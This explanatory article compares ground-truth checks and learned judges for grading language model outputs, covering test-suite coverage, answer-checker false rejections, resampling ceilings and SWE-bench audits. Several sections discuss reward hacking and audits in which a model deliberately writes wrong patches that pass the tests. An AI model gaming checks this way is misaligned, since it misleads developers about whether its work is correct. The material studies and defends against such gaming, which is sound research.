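# Ground-truth checks and learned judges in evaluating language model outputs

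## What checks and judges measure

Evaluating a language model means deciding whether each of its many outputs is good. These may be computer programs, mathematical proofs, exam answers, reports or advice. People are too slow and too expensive to grade more than a fraction of them, so developers automate the grading. They can use a ground-truth check, which is a fixed procedure that runs the output, as unit tests do with a program, or compares it with a reference. They can also use a learned judge, which is a second model that assesses the output.

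Researchers often call both ground-truth checks and learned judges "verifiers". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, uses the word for answer checkers, programs that execute code or proofs, and language models that judge. The distinction between checks and judges matters because only a judge's verdict depends on what a model learned from data.

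Ground-truth checks and learned judges both stand in for the intended objective, which is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not that person wrote it down. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case where a test result didn't match that objective. In a test about booking a flight, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written, although by Anthropic's account it had found a better solution for the user.

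A toy programming task that Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use as an illustration is enough to show objective, check and judge side by side. Given a sorted array and a number k, return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or -1 if k is absent. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the right answer is 1. Suppose a model submits this:

```python
def find(arr, k):
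    lo, hi = 0, len(arr) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if arr[mid] == k:
            return mid
        if arr[mid] < k:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

This is ordinary binary search, which halves the range until it lands on k and then stops. On the array above it lands on position 2 and returns 2, which is a position of 20 but not the leftmost one. When k occurs once, or not at all, the program is right. (The repair is small: store the position and keep searching to its left.)

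Agarwal and colleagues write the objective as a relation R between inputs and outputs. The pair (x, y) belongs to R when y is an acceptable output for the valid input x, and a program p is correct when (x, p(x)) belongs to R for every valid x. In practice nobody has all of R, so graders need a substitute.

### How a check reaches a verdict

The simplest substitute is an answer comparison. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes it as a program that extracts a piece of the model's text, normalises it and compares it with a reference answer. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) spells out one such procedure for mathematics problems:

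1. The program takes the last expression that the model placed in a box. If there is no box, it accepts an explicit phrase such as "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the text, because a stray digit from the working could match the reference by luck.
2. It rewrites the answer and the reference in a standard form, which removes units and currency signs and puts fractions and roots into one notation. If the two now match, it accepts.
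3. If they do not match but both are numbers, it compares them with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.
4. As a last resort it subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result symbolically, and accepts if the difference is zero. Each attempt gets five seconds.

The later steps are for cases like Gupta and Joshi's example of "1/2" against "0.5". The two are equal, but a program that compares only the characters may reject the answer.

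A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each with its acceptable outputs. A harness runs the submitted program on every input and accepts it if every result is acceptable. Real suites can be more elaborate. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problem reports in Python projects, passes a solution only if, as Anthropic describes it, the change fixes the failing tests without breaking the existing ones. The verdict covers only the listed inputs. For the search task, a suite might have two tests on the array 3, 5, 8, where k = 5 should give 1 and k = 4 should give -1. The flawed program passes both, but it fails a third test on the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20, because it returns 2 instead of 1.

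A program verifier replaces the list with a formal specification, a statement in a logical language of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for them. Agarwal and colleagues work with Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. For the search task the precondition would require an array in ascending order, with repeats allowed. The postcondition would require one of two things:

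- the output is -1 and no element equals k; or
- the output is a position pos with arr[pos] = k, and arr[i] ≠ k for every i < pos.

Verus derives logical conditions from the program and the specification and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. If Z3 proves them all, the program meets the specification on every valid input. A failure is less informative, because Z3 can also time out on a true condition. The flawed program cannot pass because it violates the clause about i < pos, but it can pass if that clause is removed. The proof therefore guarantees what the task-setter wanted only if the specification is faithful, that is, if it accepts exactly the behaviour the informal task allows.

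Proof checkers apply the same kind of check to mathematics. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or a model states a theorem formally and then builds a proof with commands called tactics. The tactics produce a proof term, an object in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks it. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. Rocq Prover's *Core language*, the documentation of a similar system, explains how such a check works. Every proof term has a type, which corresponds to a theorem statement, and the kernel verifies that the term has the type it should.

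An accepted proof establishes the formal statement as given, but Lean's manual states that the software cannot check whether that statement is the one somebody intended. One could state in Lean that the search program returns the leftmost position of k for every sorted array that contains k. No proof of this exists for the flawed program, because the statement is false.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

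A prompted judge is the quickest kind to set up. A developer gives an existing language model the output and instructions for grading it, then takes the verdict from the model's reply. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tried three formats: comparing two answers and picking the better one or declaring a tie, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution in view.

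Putting a reference solution in the prompt does not turn a judge into a check, because a model still decides whether the answer matches. Giving the judge tools does not make it a check either. You et al. survey judges that execute code, inspect files or look up documents before they decide. Such a judge might run the search program on an array with repeated values and find that it fails. That failure is excellent evidence, but a model still chose the array and interpreted the result.

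A reward model is a judge that developers train for the purpose. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes the usual construction. The prompt x and the response y go into a language model as one sequence, and a linear layer maps the internal representation at the final token to a single number, r(x, y). The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that response y⁺ beats response y⁻ is

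σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over the labelled pairs. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so the training objective does not fix any score as the line between correct and incorrect.

The labels used to train a learned judge are opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The labels can also come from another learned judge instead of people. To train the reward model that scored helpfulness in its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times in random order.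 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference, 66,000 in all.

A rubric judge scores outputs against a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. Some rubrics score several dimensions on a scale, and others, which the paper calls atomic, break quality down into yes-or-no questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for scoring the yes-or-no kind. Each criterion has a weight, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesired one, and a language model decides whether each criterion holds. The score is the sum of the weights of the desired properties that are present and the absolute weights of the undesired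 ones that are absent, divided by the sum of all absolute weights.

Suppose the task is to write the search program and explain it to a beginner. The rubric has three lines: "returns the leftmost position" (weight 5), "explains why the array must be sorted" (2) and "uses unexplained jargon" (−3). The judge wrongly marks the flawed program as meeting the first line, and finds neither the explanation nor any jargon. The score is (5 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. If the judge had caught the bug, the score would have been 0.3.

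*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns long research reports, gives the judge one criterion at a time and divides its integer score, from 0 to 4, by 4. Listing separate criteria makes a verdict easier to inspect, but a model still assigns every score, and *Autorubric* (2026) points out that rubric scores are interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

### False acceptance and false rejection

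Any procedure that sorts outputs into correct and incorrect can go wrong in two directions.

| | Scored as correct | Scored as incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection (false negative): a string comparison turns down "0.5" because the reference is "1/2" |
| **Output is incorrect** | False acceptance (false positive): a suite without repeated values passes the flawed search program | Right verdict |

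The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs that get through, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that do not. They have different denominators, which makes overall accuracy a poor guide to either. Take 100 programs, 80 correct and 20 flawed, and a grader that rejects 8 of the correct ones and accepts 5 of the flawed ones. It is right 87 times out of 100, yet it lets through a quarter of the bad programs. (Youden's index, one minus both rates, puts the two into one figure, here 0.65.)

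Filling in the table requires a reference standard, which is the measure used to decide which outputs are correct. Zheng and colleagues used human votes. On MT-bench, their set of open-ended questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models, which they treat as a stronger reference but expressly not as ground truth. Agarwal and colleagues used a check that ran formal specifications on test cases. An OpenAI model acting as judge had approved 49 of the 191 specifications that were faulty according to those results. Researchers can therefore use a check to count a judge's errors, or they can count the errors of the check itself.

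### Scoring a model and training one

Developers can use verdicts to evaluate a model or to train it. To evaluate a finished model, a developer can run it on a set of tasks and report the share that passed. During training, the developer can reward the model for each pass, which affects what it produces later. Xin notes that the same answer-checking programs are used for both purposes.

Training on a check's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the loop. The model generates several solutions to a question, the check returns 1 or 0 for each, and an update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts per question and adjusted each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If two programs out of four pass, the passing ones get +1 and the failing ones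 get −1. A flawed program that passes gets the same +1 as a correct one. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to raise a model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The loop can also use a judge's scores, as Mahmoud and colleagues do with rubrics.

### The argument for letting the check decide

Developers who could use either have often preferred checks to learned judges. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek said it used rule-based validation wherever possible because it is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". It used no learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to raise its score without doing what its developers wanted. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the rewards from checks "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy" (the model in training).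 The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says their key advantage is the "absence of reward model error", but notes one exception, which is that incorrect solutions can pass. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training against a learned judge as teaching a model taste, and training against a program as teaching it judgment.

These preferences are based on a more general argument that a check, where one exists, should settle any dispute with a judge. Suppose the binary search above passes its tests, but a judge rejects it with the comment that repeated values will break it. Or suppose a program fails its tests, but the judge approves it. On this argument, the developer sides with the tests in both cases and records an error by the judge. This policy and the wider use of checks to calibrate judges and train models rest on five premises.

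1. *What passes is correct.* If the tests accept the search program, it returns the leftmost position on every valid input, and not just on the inputs in the suite.
2. *What is correct passes.* Every right program gets through, however unusual its design, and so does every right answer, however the model wrote it.
3. *What the check states is what the person who set the task wanted.* If the tests demand the leftmost position, then the leftmost position is what that person needed, and nothing that mattered to them is missing from the tests.
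4. *A judge's agreement with the check shows how far to trust the judge elsewhere.* A judge that matches the tests on 95 search programs out of 100 has earned similar trust on work that no test can score, such as the explanation for a beginner.
5. *The verdicts stay reliable when developers train a model on them.* An error rate that researchers measured on a finished model's programs still holds after thousands of updates that reward the model for passing.

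## Incorrect programs that pass their tests

The first premise is that a program that passes its tests is correct. The flawed binary search is a counterexample whenever its test suite lacks an array that exposes the flaw, and fewer arrays do so than one might expect, even among those that repeat k. On the array 5, 5, 8, 9, 12 with k = 5, the program checks position 2, finds 8, moves left and returns position 0, which is correct. On 3, 7, 7 with k = 7, it checks position 1 first and returns it, which is also correct. In an array of five elements, it fails only if positions 1 and 2 both hold k, because it then stops at position 2 without checking the copy to its left.

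A person who writes three or four tests by hand will probably include a value that is present, a value that is absent and perhaps an empty array. The flawed program passes all of these tests. Even someone who thinks to test repeated values could choose 3, 7, 7, which the program also handles correctly.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a share p of the inputs that some random generator produces. One test from that generator misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, that is 94% for 3 tests and 12% for 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 105.4 in an enlarged version called MBPP+.

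The same calculation can be used to bound p when a program passes its tests. A program that is wrong on 2.8% of inputs or more has at most about a 5% chance of passing 105 random tests, so a pass is decent evidence that p is lower than that. With 3 tests the corresponding bound is 63%, so a pass is hardly evidence that the program is correct. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim et al., 2026) applies this bound to the tests themselves. If a test has caught M randomly drawn faulty variants of a program and missed none, we can be 95% confident that it would miss at most a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/M) of further such variants.

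The probability p that a random test exposes the fault depends on the test generator. Take arrays of five numbers drawn from 1 to 1,000, with k picked from the array. In about 0.4% of them k appears more than once, and in about a quarter of those the copies are in positions where the flawed program fails, so p is roughly 0.1%. A suite of 105 such tests misses the fault 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 tests to reduce that to 5%. If the numbers are drawn from 1 to 10 instead, p rises to about 10% for the same program, and 29 tests are enough. A user who searches a log full of identical timestamps will run into the fault constantly, whatever p was under the tester's generator.

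Tests may also not be independent of one another. Hand-written tests come from one person's understanding of the task, and if that person didn't think of repeated values, writing more tests won't cover them. The problem is worse when a model tests its own work, because the test can share the program's mistake. Mohsin and colleagues had a coding model write tests and ran them on a fixed collection of repairs that they had already labelled. Of the repairs that the tests accepted, 26.8% were correct. Training the model to write tests that separate good repairs from bad ones raised this to 41.7%.

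The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of the general point around 1970, when he wrote that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He allowed exceptions, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can try them all, and any passed test rules out a bug on the input it used. Trying every input within a small range can also be useful in practice. There are 56 sorted arrays of up to five elements with values from 1 to 3, which make 168 tests with three choices of k. These tests expose the flawed search (the array 1, 1, 1 is enough), which 105 random tests from the wide range would most likely have missed. Passing all 168 would still not show that a search works on arrays of six elements.

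Each added test also needs a correct expected output. Software engineers call the source of that output an "oracle", and the test oracle problem is that inputs are easy to generate but correct outputs often are not. The problem is mild for the search task, because a program that scans from left to right until it finds k is slow but hard to get wrong, and it can supply the answer for any number of arrays. For a change to a large web framework, there may be no second program to consult, so somebody has to work out each result or trust the existing fix. A mistake in the expected output can make a test reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 20, a tester who counts positions from one instead of zero would expect 2, which is the flawed program's answer, when the correct answer is 1.

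### How often wrong programs get through

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) made an early large measurement of this problem on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. It introduced EvalPlus, a tool that gets new test inputs from a language model and produces more by making small changes to them (mutation). The enlarged suite had about 80 times as many tests as the original. Gupta and Joshi report that it lowered pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes, by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. Researchers had been counting programs that failed only the added tests as correct. EvalPlus also produced a reduced suite, 47 times smaller than the enlarged one, that was about as good at finding faults, so most of the added tests were redundant.

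Failing an added test does not prove that a program is wrong. Zhang used written rules and human adjudication to review 2,821 cases in which a small model's program had passed MBPP's original tests but failed the MBPP+ ones. Zhang verified a bug in 47.57% of them. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%. Some of the other failures may come from errors in MBPP+, whose users have reported wrong tests and wrong reference solutions on individual tasks. The original tests do pass some incorrect programs, but a count based on MBPP+ alone could overstate the number by a factor of two.

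Unlike HumanEval and MBPP, which are exercises, SWE-bench Verified uses tests written by people on real projects who already had the fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined whether the tests for 49 of its tasks would accept a wrong patch (a change to existing code). Rajan used a language model as the attacker, ran its patches, and compared the ones that passed with the project's own fix on additional inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so any such rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests.

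These figures need some discounting. A patch that behaves differently from the project's fix may be a legitimate alternative, and counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacker had also seen part of the fix. Without seeing it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. Rajan's first version put the Sonnet 4 rate at 28.6%. The lower figure came after a check by execution found that three of the 14 tasks counted as vulnerable had passed only with the genuine fix.

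An attack shows what a suite permits. What models submit when nobody has told them to cheat is another matter, and there Rajan found lower rates:

| Source of the passing patches | Number checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (public leaderboard) | 142 | 2.8% |
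| DeepSWE 1.1 (public leaderboard) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

The first two rows leave out patches identical to the reference fix. In every row, the procedure ran the patch beside the reference, and language models decided whether a difference was an error. No person labelled the cases. The measured error rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, generates tests aimed at requirements a patch may have violated. It refuted 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, where Rajan confirmed errors in 0.9% of passing patches. The two audits used different models and runs as well as different rules. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, and the true rate may be well above it.

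The largest study, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers three collections of training tasks. It starts from the usual validation for such collections, which requires the tests to fail on the original faulty code and pass once the reference fix is in place. This validation tries a suite on exactly two programs. A suite for the search task could meet the requirement by rejecting a program that always returns -1 and accepting the correct one, and the flawed binary search would still pass.

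Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 met the requirement. Liu and colleagues then gave a language model the problem report, the tests, the reference fix and a working copy of the project. The model wrote two kinds of patch for a task:

- plausible but wrong ones, such as a partial fix that covers the reported case and not the general one;
- correct ones that solve the problem in a different way from the reference.

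It ran both kinds of patch through the program that computes rewards during training. A wrong patch earned full reward on 30.0% of the tasks, and the test suite rejected a correct alternative on 17.6%. Checking for overly strict suites makes the finding about loose ones more believable, because a procedure that looked only for loose suites might have been biased toward finding them.

The execution results are solid, but a model still judged which patches were wrong. Some errors are obvious enough that they hardly need a judge. One task in the image library Pillow requires a function that inverts black-and-white images, but its only deciding test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes. The 30.0% is also a minimum in one respect, because a model may fail to find a wrong patch that passes even when one exists. The highest rate, 35.5%,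 was in Scale-SWE, a collection in which a model writes the problem description from the tests. This makes the description more likely to mention whatever the tests require, but a patch that ignores half the description can still pass.

### The ceiling on trying again

Developers often let a model attempt a task repeatedly until something passes the tests, and keep that. Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts are correct and pass, 5% are wrong and pass, and the other 65% fail. A failed attempt only means that the model tries again with the same odds. The chance that the first accepted attempt is correct is therefore

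0.30 + 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.65² × 0.30 + … = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

More attempts make it likelier that something passes, and have no effect on the odds that what passes is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a limited number of attempts N. If a is the share of attempts that are correct and accepted, and s is the share accepted, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). In the example, where the tests reject no correct attempt:

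| Attempts allowed | At least one is correct | The accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 75.8% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 85.7% |

The faulty tests do almost no harm in the first few attempts. By 20 attempts, the model has nearly always produced a correct program, but one time in seven the developer still ends up with an incorrect one.

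*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the ceiling as Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)), where π is the share of attempts that are correct, T is the share of correct attempts that the check accepts, and F is the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts. In the example, π is 30%, T is 100%, and F is 5/70, or 7.1%. On a harder task where only 3% of attempts are correct, with T and F unchanged, the ceiling drops from 86% to 30%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of correctness on harder tasks, where developers would most like to use extra attempts to succeed.

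Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP. They generated at least 200 programs per task and model for the first and 50 for the second, used the original tests to accept or reject them, and used the enlarged suites to decide which accepted programs were really correct. The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, even an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. (The effect came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests.)

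Stronger models write fewer incorrect programs, but Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that they have a higher false acceptance rate, meaning that a larger share of their incorrect programs pass the tests. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass. Its ceiling is still 96%, against 86% for the weaker model above, even though its false acceptance rate is twice as high.

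Stroebl and colleagues also gave one point for a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong one that passed its tests, and looked for the number of attempts with the highest average score. With a realistic penalty, the best number was often below 10, even with no deduction for computation, because the tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts are the hard ones. When the deduction for a wrong program exceeded the credit for a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

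When a check gives a score, such as the share of tests passed, a developer can raise the score required for acceptance and generate more attempts until one reaches it. Dorner and colleagues prove that the first few attempts generally can't show where the accuracy of this approach will level off. Two scoring methods can give identical accuracy while the required score is low, but as it rises, one can approach perfect accuracy while the other stops improving. This is because the early results depend on how a method scores outputs that almost any grader would reject, while the later ones depend on whether its highest scores go to correct outputs.

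### Repairing the suites

Defenders of checks can fairly reply that a weak suite is a reason to write a better one. Once somebody has found a wrong program that passes, the (1 − p)ⁿ calculation no longer matters, because a tester can write a test for that fault instead of waiting to hit it by chance. For the search task, the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is a more useful test than a thousand random ones.

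Repairing weak tests works at scale, at least in part. Rajan confirmed 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data and, for 290 of them, obtained a new test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite the 5,351 suites that had accepted wrong patches, and 91.7% of the attempts produced a suite that still accepted the reference patch and rejected the original faulty code. A model trained on the new suites then did better on held-out tasks than one trained on the old suites. In one repaired task, involving a tool that processes documentation files, a wrong patch had listed only the two file extensions from the example. The new tests use a custom extension, so that patch fails. But Liu and colleagues confirmed on only 20 tasks that the repaired suite rejects a known wrong patch, so the evidence that the other suites improved is indirect.

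People can do the repairs too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests for a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and succeeded on 23.

The added tests can be wrong too. In Rajan's repair experiment, a language model wrote new tests for weak suites, and 61.9% of those that produced a pass or fail result failed on the reference fix. Some had wrong import paths, for instance, or asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running each new test on the reference easily filters out these faulty tests if the reference is correct, but Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. This filter also misses tests that require a program to work the same way as the reference. Adding such a test to a suite that was too loose makes it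 reject correct programs, an error that OpenAI's audits have found in SWE-bench Verified.

Asking a judge whether a new test works is a poor substitute for running the test. Rajan's judge predicted 92 times that a test would block a particular wrong patch. Running the tests could check 61 of these verdicts, and 31 were right. In the run that allowed the cleanest comparison, the judge classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, and execution confirmed one.

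The search program passes its tests, but the judge's objection is that repeated values will break it. The developer can check this by running the program on a few arrays with repeated values and comparing its answers with those of a left-to-right scan, which gives the right answer for this task. The existing tests can't resolve the dispute because they never covered repeated values, and relying on the judge alone would be risky, given how often Rajan's judge was wrong about what a test would do.

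## Correct answers that checks reject

The second premise is that correct outputs pass. A program that compares only characters violates this premise when it rejects "0.5" because the reference is "1/2". Better answer checkers use extraction, normalisation and symbolic comparison to avoid such errors, but any of the three can fail.

### How a comparison fails

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction as collecting every candidate answer in a response and choosing the one that best suits the question. In practice, a search pattern usually makes the choice, and it chooses badly when the model works through several intermediate results or changes its answer near the end. Even a short introduction can cause a correct answer to be rejected. When Xin put "The answer is" in front of correct answers, three checkers accepted between 28.2% and 48.9% of them. Not all of these checkers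 are presented as tools for extracting answers, so Xin counts this as a mismatch between tool and input rather than a defect, but the rejections lower the model's score either way.

A checker has to parse an expression before normalising it, and the parser may lose part of it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, mentions a parser that dropped the exponent from a². Later steps then cannot distinguish a² from a. Skywork's developers also had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because parsing it without the box could change the expression.

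Symbolic comparison easily matches "1/2" with "0.5", since their difference is zero, but it has more trouble with unfamiliar notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the reference answer was the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The two are equal for every n, but the rule-based checker rejected the model's answer.

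Better algebra would fix that case, but not another of their examples, in which a problem asks for an angle, the reference is π/4, and the model answers 45°. As plain numbers these are about 0.785 and 45, so their difference is not close to zero. They are the same answer only because the question is about an angle, and a checker that receives only the two expressions lacks that information. "3 hours" and "180 minutes" raise a similar difficulty.

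### How many correct answers are lost

To count false rejections without relying on anyone's opinion, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and submitted the results to four checkers. Any rejection was therefore an error. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle.

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
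| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Math-Verify is a widely used library from the company Hugging Face. Both settings accept one half written as a fraction in LaTeX, the notation models usually use for mathematics, but reject the same fraction followed by a full stop. The string normaliser has the best overall figure, but it rejected 25.4% of the rewrites that exchange fractions and decimals. All of the cascade's 12.7% loss came from crashes and other failures to return a verdict rather than wrong rejections, so it needs a different fix.

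These percentages show that a score depends on the checker's configuration, which papers seldom report. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, although that count includes some forms the plain setting is not meant to handle. The percentages do not predict how many points a real model loses, because models end their answers with stray full stops less often than Xin's program did.

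Making a checker more tolerant can cause it to accept wrong answers. Xin's cascade accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more.

Huang and colleagues measured how often checks reject correct answers in real model responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each question, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels as the standard for judging the checks, so their reference standard was itself a learned judge.

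On answers from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based checkers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. This is much better than the test suites in the previous section, and it supports the first premise for short mathematical answers. The checkers' recall, the share of correct answers they accept, averaged 0.86 to 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On a dataset of general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Math-Verify's recall was 0.47, at which a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would score about 38%.

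Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving hard questions that weaker models can't, because the answers to those questions are harder to compare. If so, rule-based checkers make strong models look closer to weak ones than they are.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models then marked these answers again, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

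This figure is a share of the rejected responses, though the paper's abstract applies it to all of the model's responses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 860 of them correct, and a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10% of the correct ones. The checker mistakenly rejects 86 answers, which is 38% of its 226 rejections but only 8.6% of all answers. A modest false rejection rate is therefore enough to produce the headline number. If the model improves to 950 correct answers and the checker stays the same, 95 of its 145 rejections are mistaken, or 66%. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of an error when the model is better.

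False rejections also waste training data. DeepSeek's method, described earlier, compares each attempt with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a question on which every attempt scores 0. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier rejected every attempt on 50% of the questions. According to the language models' labels, every attempt was actually wrong on only 35%, so on the other 15% the model solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

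### Tests that require unstated details

Tests can reject correct programs in a similar way. Suppose the tests for the search task begin by importing a function named `find_leftmost`, although the task description never gives a name. A program that returns the right position for every array will fail at the import if its function is called `find`.

The tests in SWE-bench are prone to this because developers wrote them to accompany one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* already listed overly specific tests among the faults of the original benchmark. To remove them, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The problem survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, in which at least six experienced engineers examined each problem and a further team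 confirmed any fault they found. The audit found material flaws in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that enforce a particular implementation, so that many working solutions fail;
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description does not mention;
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A faulty test is one reason a model would keep failing, so the rate cannot be extended to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and did not examine the other 362. Still, the findings mean that many of the remaining failures on the benchmark were weak evidence about the models.

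In one problem from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, the tests enforce one implementation. The task, as described, is to show Python's type hints in diagrams. The project's own fix happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails with an import error.

In an example from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p, and according to the description it misses the root 0 when p divides a. The project's fix dealt with three reports about the function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two reports.

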